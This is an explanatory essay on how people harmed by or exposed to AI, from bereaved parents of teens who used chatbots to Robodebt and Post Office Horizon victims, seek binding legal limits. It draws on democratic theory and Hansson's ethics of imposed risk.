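# How groups harmed by or exposed to AI take part in setting binding limits on it

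## What counts as a harmed group, an exposed group and a binding limit

People who have been injured by a technology, or who live with a risk from it, have sometimes sought limits on the technology as well as redress for themselves. Survivors of atomic bombs and landmines joined campaigns for treaties against those weapons. People are now making claims over artificial intelligence (AI), including parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death and residents who object to the data centres that supply AI companies with computing power. Some have received money or a promise, and fewer have seen a legislature, a court or a permitting authority restrict what a company may do.

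Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to AI-generated characters. His family's lawsuit was the first of several against Character.AI and Google. In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The filings contain no admission of liability, and the parties have not disclosed the terms.

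Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a statute that lawmakers had named Adam's Law. Adam's mother spoke at the event, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). From July 2027, the statute will limit a child's time with a companion chatbot (one able to sustain a relationship with its user) to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. Unlike a settlement, which binds only the parties who sign it, the law will also apply to companies that no family has sued.

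### Who belongs to which group

A harmed group consists of people who have already been injured by a technology, including the bereaved. An exposed group consists of people at risk from a technology that has not injured them. A proxy is a person or organisation that speaks for harmed or exposed people without being one of them.

"Injury" needs a fairly wide meaning here. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies and governments respond to AI incidents, defines harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. This includes lost income and harms that the victim never notices. Because the definition requires causation, a company can contest who counts as harmed. The Raines' loss of their son is undisputed, for example, but OpenAI denies that its product is to blame and has pointed to his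 misuse of ChatGPT, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Waiting for a verdict before counting anyone as harmed would exclude most claimants for years, since few of the lawsuits that Xiao and colleagues looked at had been resolved. It seems more workable to count people who have a real injury and a serious case about its cause, while acknowledging that the cause is disputed.

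A bereaved parent belongs to a harmed group in her own right, not merely as a stand-in for her child. A person wrongly refused a benefit by software also belongs to a harmed group from the day of the refusal, even if the refusal letter doesn't mention software.

A town beside a data centre is harder to classify because it can contain both exposed and harmed groups. Residents who fear for their water supply or electricity bills are exposed, while households whose bills have already risen because of the data centre have been harmed. The same distinction applies to content moderators, who screen violent or sexual material for platforms or label it so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. The job exposes all of them, and each moderator it makes ill joins the harmed group. When the labels are used to train a model, this harm occurs before the model has any customers.

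Everyone alive is also an exposed group if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This group has no living outsiders who could act as proxies, and nobody in it has an obviously better claim than anyone else to speak for the rest.

Proxies are common in the other cases. Common Sense Media, for example, a non-profit that works on children and technology, backed a Californian chatbot bill in 2025. Lawyers are also proxies, as are most sympathetic legislators. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes those who wrote Adam's Law as having worked "side by side with families", but that description comes from the proxies themselves. A rule that proxies win on a group's behalf is weak evidence that the group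 itself took part. There is still nothing wrong with having a proxy, and a refused claimant who does not know about the software may have no other way to be heard.

### What makes a limit binding

A binding limit is a rule that forbids or caps something a developer or user does and that a court, regulator or treaty body can enforce. Several familiar responses to harm meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

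Compensation pays for an injury without changing the product, but it and binding limits often appear in the same case. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy of 15 who died in April 2026, are suing OpenAI for damages and also want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until somebody independent has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). An order restricting access would be a binding limit. Settlements can also combine the two. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to resolve a lawsuit by several US states, in a settlement that also includes time limits for teenagers on its platforms. Whether a settlement sets a binding limit therefore depends on its terms and who can enforce them.

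A duty to disclose is enforceable but restricts very little. New York City requires employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring and to publish audits of it, but, as Xiao and colleagues point out, it does not require them to correct a bias that an audit finds. A statute can contain both disclosure duties and limits, so each clause has to be classified separately. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's earlier chatbot statute, SB 243, requires companies to disclose to users that they are talking to a machine wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Another clause of the same statute sets a limit by forbidding a company to let its companion chatbot engage with users at all unless the company maintains a protocol against producing suicidal content.

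A company policy, by contrast, may restrict a great deal, but no outsider can enforce it. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. On paper this is stricter than Adam's Law, which allows a child two hours a day, but the company could drop the policy at any time. A voluntary pledge is a similar restriction that the company has also promised to the public or to a government, so breaking it does some damage to its reputation.

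Campaigners often speak of "red lines". Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) defines these as clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, and contrasts them with harms that better design or oversight can reduce. Binding limits include caps and conditions as well as prohibitions, but a red line becomes a binding limit only when an authority adopts it.

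Xiao and colleagues coded 1,060 AI incidents recorded before December 2024, mostly with a language model that agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a test sample. Companies or other perpetrators made a public statement in 51% of incidents, compensation followed in 6%, and a law or policy changed in 7%. The 7% overstates the number of binding limits because it includes changes such as TikTok's translation of its privacy policy into Dutch, as well as a South Korean ban on possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes. Governments and regulators led 54 of these 79 changes, about 5% of all incidents. Some penalties in a separate category were also limits, including a five-year ban on facial recognition that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The share of incidents that led to a binding limit is therefore small but unknown. Affected users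 initiated none of the changes of law or policy in the data, though this may partly reflect the method, because a coder recording who changed a law will nearly always name the government, even if others pressed for the change.

A binding limit can take any of these legal forms:

- A treaty, which binds states, and which usually reaches companies only once those states pass laws of their own.
- A statute, such as Adam's Law.
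- A court order, or a regulator's order with similar force. The FTC's case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal ended in a $5 billion fine and a consent order lasting 20 years.
- A collective agreement between an employer and a union. Content moderators could, for instance, bargain for a maximum number of hours a day with violent material.
- A permit or zoning decision. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned the construction of data centres for a year, as KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports.

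The body that adopts a limit needs the authority to do so, whatever form the limit takes. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a similar ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them that a county had no power to adopt one.

### Where a limit can act

An AI system passes through several stages before it affects anyone outside the company, and a rule can apply at each one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the technical tools regulators would need, divides its subject into data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Splitting the later stages further gives six in total.

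A development limit is a binding limit on the data, computing power or training used to make an AI system, or on the system's capabilities. A deployment limit is a binding limit on how a finished system is released, offered or used. Two of the examples below come from the May 2025 version of AB 1064, a Californian bill on chatbots and other AI systems for children, which is analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The text of Adam's Law is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), and the New York example is from Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

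| Point | Kind of limit | Example | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Development | AB 1064: no training of the covered systems on children's personal information without consent | Never became law | California Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Computing power | Development | New York: a one-year halt to new permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Announced July 2026 | Reuters |
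| Training | Development | AB 1064: developers may not design, code or otherwise produce the covered systems for children | Never became law | California Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Release | Deployment | Adam's Law: no new or substantially modified chatbot for children before a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks | Applies from July 2027 | GovBuddy |
| Deployment | Deployment | Adam's Law: two hours a day for a child, by default | Applies from July 2027 | GovBuddy |
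| Use | Deployment | FTC: Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for five years | Order issued | Xiao and colleagues |

A rule's kind depends on the point at which it acts, not on its supporters' aims. New York's governor justified the halt by citing utility bills and natural resources, but it is still a development limit because it holds back the supply of computing power. It also affects more than AI development, since data centres run finished chatbots as well as training new ones, and many do work unrelated to AI. A bill in the US Congress targets AI itself. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, as Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* explains.

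A proposal can change from a development limit to a deployment limit, as AB 1064 did before the governor vetoed it. The May 2025 version would have restricted what developers could build and what they could train on. The state Senate then narrowed the bill, and the version that reached the governor would only have prohibited making certain companion chatbots available to children, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

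The distinction matters because each kind of limit leaves different things unrestricted. Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, and a company can meet the two-hour cap by building a timer into its app. The company doesn't have to change the underlying model or its plans for the next training run, the computation that turns a body of data into a new model. That new model may be able to do things nobody had in mind when writing the rule.

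A deployment limit affects the next training run only if its cost or liability extends to training. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one such violation affecting 100,000 children could cost $500 million. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or flattering a child excessively, and a company may find it cheaper to train that behaviour out of a model than to filter it afterwards. That would change how the company trains its models, but probably not how much training it does. Lawyers for the families suing Character.AI tried to extend liability to earlier development, arguing that Google bore responsibility because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there. If the settlement goes through, no court will rule on that argument.

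One clause of Adam's Law is a borderline case. It forbids companies from using the personal information that a chatbot gathers from a child, except as needed for purposes such as providing the service, keeping users safe and complying with the law. The clause doesn't refer to training, but a strict reading would keep children's conversations out of the data for the next model. A company might argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service.

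Limits on development are not always stronger than limits on use. A halt to new data centres does nothing for a teenager using an existing chatbot, and a timer in an app does little for a town worried about its water. Both kinds of limit are also hard to enforce. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying training data, verifying what a data centre is computing, and conducting verifiable audits of deployed systems as unsolved problems.

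Groups that want either kind of limit on AI face two further difficulties. Many people harmed by an AI system cannot tell that AI harmed them, or which system did. The harm is also often spread thinly across a great many people who do not know each other, so no small group has both a strong reason to organise and an easy way to do it.

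## Does being harmed or exposed give a right to take part?

A legislature could pass a law like Adam's Law without hearing from a single bereaved parent, and a court could enforce it just as well. Philosophers of democracy disagree about whether leaving the parents out would wrong them. The usual argument that it would goes like this:

1. A decision is legitimate only if the people whose interests it affects can influence it.
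2. Decisions about AI affect the interests of harmed and exposed groups.
3. Decisions about AI are therefore legitimate only if these groups can influence them.

### The all-affected principle

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl later restated it as a right to participate in any government whose decisions affect you.

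Dahl's version of the principle covers only governments, so it would give Adam Raine's parents a claim to influence California's legislature but not OpenAI. Other theorists apply the principle to companies as well. This matters greatly for limits on development, because companies decide what to train, often before any legislature has considered the matter. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that affected people should help set a system's objectives, data practices and acceptable level of risk. They contrast this with the rights to have an AI decision explained or to contest it, which mostly let an individual clarify or correct what a system has already produced.

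People harmed by AI were usually harmed by a decision made before anyone proposed a limit. If OpenAI's choices contributed to Adam Raine's death, they affected his parents as severely as any decision could, but Adam's Law mostly affects children who are still alive. The all-affected principle therefore gives the parents of today's teenage users, who belong to an exposed group, a more direct claim to help decide that law than it gives bereaved parents. Bereaved parents may have other grounds, such as younger children at home or knowledge that legislators lack, though whether victims know best which remedy works is a separate question. Many other harmed people are still exposed. A claimant whom software wrongly refused may have to apply again next year, and a moderator made ill by the work may still need the job.

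A bigger problem is that the principle seems to include nearly everyone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examines this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argues that the most common reading, which gives a say only to people whom a decision actually affects, is incoherent. Suppose a county will allow a data centre in one of two towns. The decision will affect only the chosen town, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over.

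Goodin's alternative is to include everyone whom the decision might affect. He counts anyone whose position would differ from the status quo under any possible outcome, which includes both towns. But somebody also has to decide which options go on the agenda, and almost anything could go on it, so he concludes that the ideal ultimately means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepts that this is impossible and instead proposes international law that would compensate affected outsiders, though compensation is a poor substitute if they want a limit.

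*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't settle who belongs in the electorate, which was its purpose. The objection has some force for AI, because the release of a popular model could affect billions of people, and a harmed group would be a tiny fraction of them.

One repair is to restrict the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination, as Mark Warren does in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. Another is to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, which Fung and Gray consider the more natural interpretation. They point out that some institutions already work roughly this way. A parent-teacher association, for instance, admits a school's parents and teachers, on the assumption that the school affects them more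 than it affects the rest of the neighbourhood. Proportional influence would give residents of a town beside a data centre far more say per person than distant users of the chatbots it runs, although a billion users with small claims could still outweigh a few thousand residents.

### The all-subjected principle

The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a say only to people whom a rule coerces, so being made worse off by the rule is not enough. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* explains the argument that laws are coercive, so the state owes everyone subject to them a justification, which requires giving those people a vote in making the laws.

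Suppose California limited the violent material that companies may use to train AI models. The limit would affect a worker in Kenya who labels such material, a user in Los Angeles who ends up with a slightly different chatbot, and a shareholder in London whose shares lose value. All three have a claim to take part under the all-affected principle, but only the user, who lives under Californian law, has one under the all-subjected principle. Neither principle alone distinguishes the worker, whom the material may be making ill, from the shareholder, who has lost some money. The all-affected principle can distinguish them only when combined with a view about which interests matter most, such as Warren's.

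Even the user's claim to take part depends on a generous reading, because this rule would coerce only the companies. On a strict reading, the people who run AI companies would have the best claim to shape a limit on AI.

The principle also does not reliably exclude foreigners. Abizadeh (2008) used it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* to argue that a state may not control its borders unilaterally, because border controls also coerce the foreigners they keep out. Goodin (2024) adds in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for counterfeiting or terrorism committed anywhere in the world. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, would narrow the principle to people who are subject to a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. This narrower version would exclude a data worker who came under a foreign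 state's rules only for the length of a contract.

The data worker may have a better argument that depends on neither principle. Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), argues that neither can settle every case. Her own example, which Fung and Gray describe, is the Brexit referendum, in which she could not vote because she lived in the United Kingdom as a non-citizen. She thinks she deserved some influence because she helped sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, not simply because the result affected her. A data worker has likewise helped make the model. The shareholder has too, in a sense, but usually already has a vote in the company.

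Alternatively, affected outsiders may need protection more than a vote. *Defining the demos* argues for limiting what a group may do to others, much as we forbid individuals to injure others. On this view, the Kenyan worker has a right not to be injured by Californian companies, whether or not anyone in California consults her.

### Hansson's argument from imposed risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson develops a right of roughly this kind. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that everyone has a prima facie right, meaning one that other considerations can override, not to have others expose them to a risk of harm to their health or property. The right can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town puts its pedestrians at some risk. Hansson therefore looks for a rule that says when exposing someone is acceptable, and he gets there by correcting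 a series of simpler rules:

- The total benefits outweigh the risk. Risk analysts usually reason this way, but the rule lets a factory put its whole health risk on its neighbours while the economic benefits go mostly to the rest of the country.
- The exposed person gains more than she risks. This protects the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most strangers' journeys.
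- Alternatively, several people run the same risk and she gains overall from the arrangement. Drivers can now accept each other's driving, but people still can't trade one kind of risk for another.
- The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She can now live near a factory whose product she never uses, because someone elsewhere lives near the factory that makes what she does use.
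- The system is also equitable. Hansson adds this because a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society altogether.

Hansson's final rule combines the last two conditions and requires a company or government to justify exposing each particular person to a risk. Showing that AI does more good than harm in total is not enough. A town beside a data centre can therefore object even if a billion distant users each gain a little. Content moderators can also object if they bear much of the psychological risk of making a model safe but receive a small share of the income from it.

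Hansson, however, defends a right to fair treatment, which is different from a right to take part. A careful regulator could in theory design an equitable system without speaking to anyone exposed to its risks. To support a right to take part, his rule needs the further premise that nobody can reliably judge whether the system works to a person's advantage without hearing from her. This seems plausible, especially when the people deciding also stand to gain. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis* (2018), Hansson sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. A company that profits from a model and also decides when it is safe to release seems to hold such a combination.

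The right applies before anyone is hurt, so exposure alone is enough to make a claim. One of Hansson's hypothetical examples shows why it should be enough. A chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, but about 10 would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which cases the chemical caused. If people had to prove that the chemical made them ill, none of them would have a claim, even though it caused about five cases.

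Exposure is very common, and most of it is trivial. Hansson reports that the thresholds usually proposed for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. He treats these as descriptions of what people accept, with no scientific authority. Many of the risks people fear from AI have no agreed figure. For a non-expert, Hansson adds, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. An exposed group can therefore have a reasonable claim to take part even when a company estimates that the danger is low.

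Benefits can help to justify a risk under Hansson's rule, but they don't amount to consent. A resident who uses a chatbot benefits from data centres in general, but using it doesn't mean she has agreed to live next to one, and deleting the app wouldn't remove the risk. Someone who signs up for a chatbot comes closer to consenting, but only to risks that she knew about and could have declined, and a child's agreement counts for less. Still, a person who gains a great deal from a system and bears an ordinary share of its risks may have no complaint under Hansson's rule, even if nobody asked her.

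### Legislatures, users and patients

Elected legislatures already represent many of these people. A bereaved Californian has a vote, and giving her a second one because of her loss would make her count for more than her neighbours. That seems a good argument against extra votes, but it doesn't apply to foreign data workers or to children, who can't vote even on a law about their own use of chatbots. It also doesn't cover decisions that never reach a legislature, such as a company's decision to start a training run.

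According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Anna Stilz objects to the all-affected principle on the grounds that a minority included in a vote may still lose it. If she is right, a harmed group may need secure legal protection more than a place in the process. Fung and Gray also summarise Terry Macdonald's more participatory conclusion that where governments are more beholden to companies than to their own citizens, affected residents are entitled to bypass those governments and take part in regulating the companies directly.

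Users who benefit from AI also have interests at stake, but they rarely organise. Suppose a company responds to a rule about children by making its companion chatbot more guarded with everyone. An adult who found it comforting loses something, but probably won't travel to a hearing to object. The all-affected principle gives this adult the same kind of claim to take part as a parent. Companies lobby to keep their products available, so they act to some extent as proxies for their users, but the two groups' interests only partly overlap.

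A better reply is that widely shared benefits can influence a decision without anyone organising. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), compares AI with the trade liberalisation of the 1990s, when gains spread across whole countries often obscured heavy losses in particular places. A governor will see users' gains in sales and growth figures, where one town's losses barely show. But those figures don't show the few users to whom the product matters a great deal, such as a housebound person who talks to it every day. A legislature that has heard only from bereaved families ought to look for such users.

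Patients are a harder case. Suppose a limit delays an AI tool that reads medical scans, and a woman dies of a cancer that the tool would have caught. Hansson's right is only a right against the actions of others, but a state that stops a willing company from supplying a willing patient is acting, just as an AI company acts when it imposes the risks of its product. So although the disease killed her, the difference seems too small to rank her claim below that of someone whom a chatbot harmed. The objection therefore succeeds in giving such patients an equal claim, but it does not weaken anyone else's.

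In practice, nobody knows who these patients are. Hansson notes that societies pay much more to rescue known individuals, such as trapped miners, than to save the same number of lives through prevention. Parents can bring a photograph of their child to a hearing, but nobody can testify as the patient whose tumour will be missed next year because a tool was delayed. Fung and Gray describe a possible example from outside AI. The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for HIV/AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, and AIDS deaths fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality grew and maternal mortality rose sharply, which some people attribute to health workers leaving primary care for AIDS treatment. A legislature that hears only from those who turn up will tend to underrate such harm, whether it comes from AI or from a limit on AI.

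### A hearing, a proportionate say or a veto

A "right to take part" could mean a right to be heard, a right to influence the decision in proportion to one's stake, or a right to block it.

The right to be heard needs the weakest premise, which is that a decision may seriously affect someone's interests or expose her to a risk that somebody must justify to her. Even critics of the all-affected principle concede much of this. Stilz allows that affected people are sometimes entitled to a voice, and Valentini thinks decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere. But a hearing must be able to change the result. IHRB reports that communities facing data centres often say companies consulted them but they still did not feel heard.

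A right to a proportionate say requires the further premise that people with more at stake should have more influence. Tännsjö notes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that some theorists would instead give everyone affected an equal chance to take part, and that proportionality fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Dahl worried that proportionality might also give more voice to people who pay more tax. Somebody would also have to measure the stakes and compare, for example, a town's interest in its water supply with a pensioner's interest in their shares.

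Bargaining alone is unlikely to give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Fung and Gray summarise an argument by Thomas Christiano, who draws on Karl Marx's observation that the party with more at stake usually has less bargaining power. A low-paid worker needs the job more than the employer needs that worker, which lets the employer set the terms. The same is probably true of a data worker and an AI company, so a proportionate say would need formal backing, such as reserved seats on a board.

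A general veto depends on the premise that nobody may impose a risk without the actual consent of everyone exposed to it. Hansson rejects this because it would let you stop me from driving in your town and let me stop you from heating your house with coal. With AI, a town could block a data centre, and a patient could block a limit on AI that puts her at risk. The existing rules would then stay in place.

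A veto is easier to defend when a decision mainly concerns one person. A woman's right to forbid a sexual deepfake of herself rests on her authority over her own image, and it restricts other people very little. That right supports a limit on how anyone uses an image generator, but it wouldn't entitle her to stop a company from training one, because that decision affects millions of other people.

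## How separate injuries become a shared claim

Few harmed people begin by asking for a rule. Someone who receives a false debt notice usually wants the debt cancelled. Moving from that goal to a rule that stops the notices takes several steps, and most injured people never complete the early ones.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) gives the best-known account of those early steps. The first is naming, when a person recognises that an experience has injured her. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to assume that anyone would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. The second step is blaming, when a worker holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible and believes that something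 could be done. The third is claiming, when he asks that party for a remedy. If it refuses or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

People drop out at every step. Some never learn that they are ill, or that software was involved in a decision about them. Others blame themselves, which makes them less likely to see the experience as an injury. Many complain to friends but not to the company. Those who consult a lawyer may hear that the case isn't worth pursuing, especially if little money is at stake.

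In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980), Richard Miller and Austin Sarat measured how often people took the later steps, using a survey of American households about serious problems, most of them involving at least $1,000. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim, 449 became disputes, 103 reached a lawyer and 50 reached a court. People with a grievance about discrimination were much less likely to make a claim, and fewer than a third did.

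Nearly three-quarters of grievances led to a claim, but the survey counted only people who already had a grievance. These figures therefore do not necessarily contradict the view of Felstiner and colleagues that most people drop out early. *Disputing in legal and nonlegal contexts*, an early critique, points out that researchers have no hope of recording many of the injuries that people never perceive. The largest loss may occur at this stage, before people recognize an injury, where nobody can measure it.

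The sequence also ends with one person's dispute, and a company can pay that person and carry on as before. A group that wants a binding limit needs to take two more steps. It needs to bring separate injuries together to show a pattern and support a common demand, a step called aggregation. It also needs to change the demand from "repair my loss" to "forbid the cause".

Felstiner and colleagues describe both changes but don't assign them a fixed place in the sequence. In one of their examples, a woman in Chicago won damages from the police for strip-searching her during a routine traffic stop, then described the case on television. Hundreds of women called the television station with similar stories. The broadcast made police practice a shared grievance again after her lawsuit had turned it into a private one.

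The demand can also shrink. Courts award only money for most unintentional injuries, so victims who wanted a manufacturer to change its product may get a payment instead, and a lawyer whose fee comes out of that payment has a reason to encourage this. Early in the twentieth century, American workers demanded much safer workplaces and accepted workers' compensation only because employers would not concede more. A class action does not necessarily change the demand, since it is often a set of individual disputes that lawyers have joined for convenience.

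### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, assigned false debts to so many people that they could combine their claims. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but its victims faced the same obstacles as people harmed by more complicated systems.

Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the Department of Human Services checked these reports against tax office records by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would receive a notice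 demanding money back. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from years before.

Such a notice discourages naming and blaming because it seems to result from the recipient's own mistake. Some people challenged their debts anyway and won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the lower tier of a federal tribunal ruled against income averaging in many cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal did not publish these rulings and the government generally did not appeal them, so one recipient's win did little to help others.

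People first combined their complaints outside the legal system. Around the start of 2017, volunteers set up #NotMyDebt, a campaign whose website collected people's accounts of debts they disputed and published them without names. A reader who had assumed she had misreported her income could now see strangers describing the same error. Power to Persuade's *Governments of Australia, consider this your debt notice* calls the campaign highly effective and names Asher Wolf, Lyndsey Jackson and a pseudonymous organiser as its leaders. The campaign's effect on the government is harder to judge, since the scheme continued for nearly three years despite the publicity.

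Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then looked for a court ruling that would apply beyond one person. It sued in early 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, but the government cut her debt to zero, leaving the court little to decide. Legal Aid brought another case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and the Federal Court made orders to that effect.

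In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action in the Federal Court of Australia, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. The case also revealed that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average recovered was just under A$2,000 per person, too little for most people to justify hiring a lawyer alone.

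Before the Federal Court approved the Robodebt settlement, the government had withdrawn the debts and promised refunds (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The settlement added A$112 million for a class of about 648,000 people, though almost a third of them received nothing (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

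By then the demand had also widened from refunds to rules. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, heard from 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and had made many people feel like criminals, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Among the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) were two general reforms of automated decisions:

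- A consistent legal framework, under which people could seek review of an automated decision, departments would explain in plain language how they automate, and outside experts could examine the algorithms.
- A body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

In both recommendations, the royal commission asked the government only to "consider" the reform, and it had no power to compel more. In July 2026, three years later, the government assigned its Attorney-General to develop a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The government had finished consulting the public in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not said when a draft would appear, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

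Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would ban the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. The ban would be binding, but the House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

Meanwhile, the government has extended automation elsewhere. In July, iTnews reported that a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed an NDIS bill the following month. In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties.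 *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of errors in the IT system and failures to implement social security policy.

Older Australians have had partial success. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has determined how much care funding they get, and human assessors could not override it even when a person's health had plainly worsened. The tool prompted 834 requests for internal review. A coalition of senators then passed a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement rather than replace it, but as of July the lower house had not passed it.

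Robodebt's victims therefore stopped the practice that harmed them by enforcing a limit that already existed in social security law. This deployment limit covers one way of calculating debts, and the victims have not yet won a general limit on automated decisions. One possible reason is that most of them had little left to gain for themselves once the government had cancelled the debts and paid refunds. A general limit would mainly protect an exposed group, the people whom the next system will assess, and most of them do not know that it will assess them.

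### The Post Office Horizon case

In Britain, the Post Office made it harder for sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, to learn that they shared a problem. When they reported unexplained shortfalls in Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, the Post Office falsely told many of them that nobody else was having the problem. Some concluded that they had made a mistake and paid the money from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting, with the Horizon shortfalls as evidence.

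In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates and others formed an alliance to find more cases. Eventually 555 people joined a group lawsuit. A single sub-postmaster could not easily rule out an error or a thief in her own branch, but hundreds of similar shortfalls in unconnected branches suggested that the software was at fault.

The Post Office settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million to share. The judge had already heard the evidence about the software, and a few days after the settlement he ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal later relied on his findings when it began quashing convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The statute was an exceptional remedy, but it put no limit on how organisations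 may use software to accuse people.

### How often AI incidents lead to a remedy or a rule

Robodebt and Horizon are famous partly because their victims got so far in pressing their claims. Xiao and colleagues give a broader picture in their study of 1,060 AI incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository that volunteers compile mainly from press reports. The researchers read 200 incidents that had led to action beyond verbal responses, listed ten kinds of response, and used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for these in the whole collection.

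The researchers found some acknowledgement of the harm, such as a company statement or a public outcry, in 54% of incidents. There was an investigation or lawsuit in 47%, which they class as attribution whether or not it established who was responsible. Only 15% led to a remedy, meaning compensation or a penalty. Reform followed in 28%, but this includes cases as minor as a company taking down a single piece of content, and elsewhere the paper gives a figure of 22% for structural responses. Only 4% of incidents led to the end of a product or feature, compared with 6% that led to compensation and 7% that led to a change in law or policy. Companies ended most of these products or features themselves, and the researchers note that similar features may return in another form.

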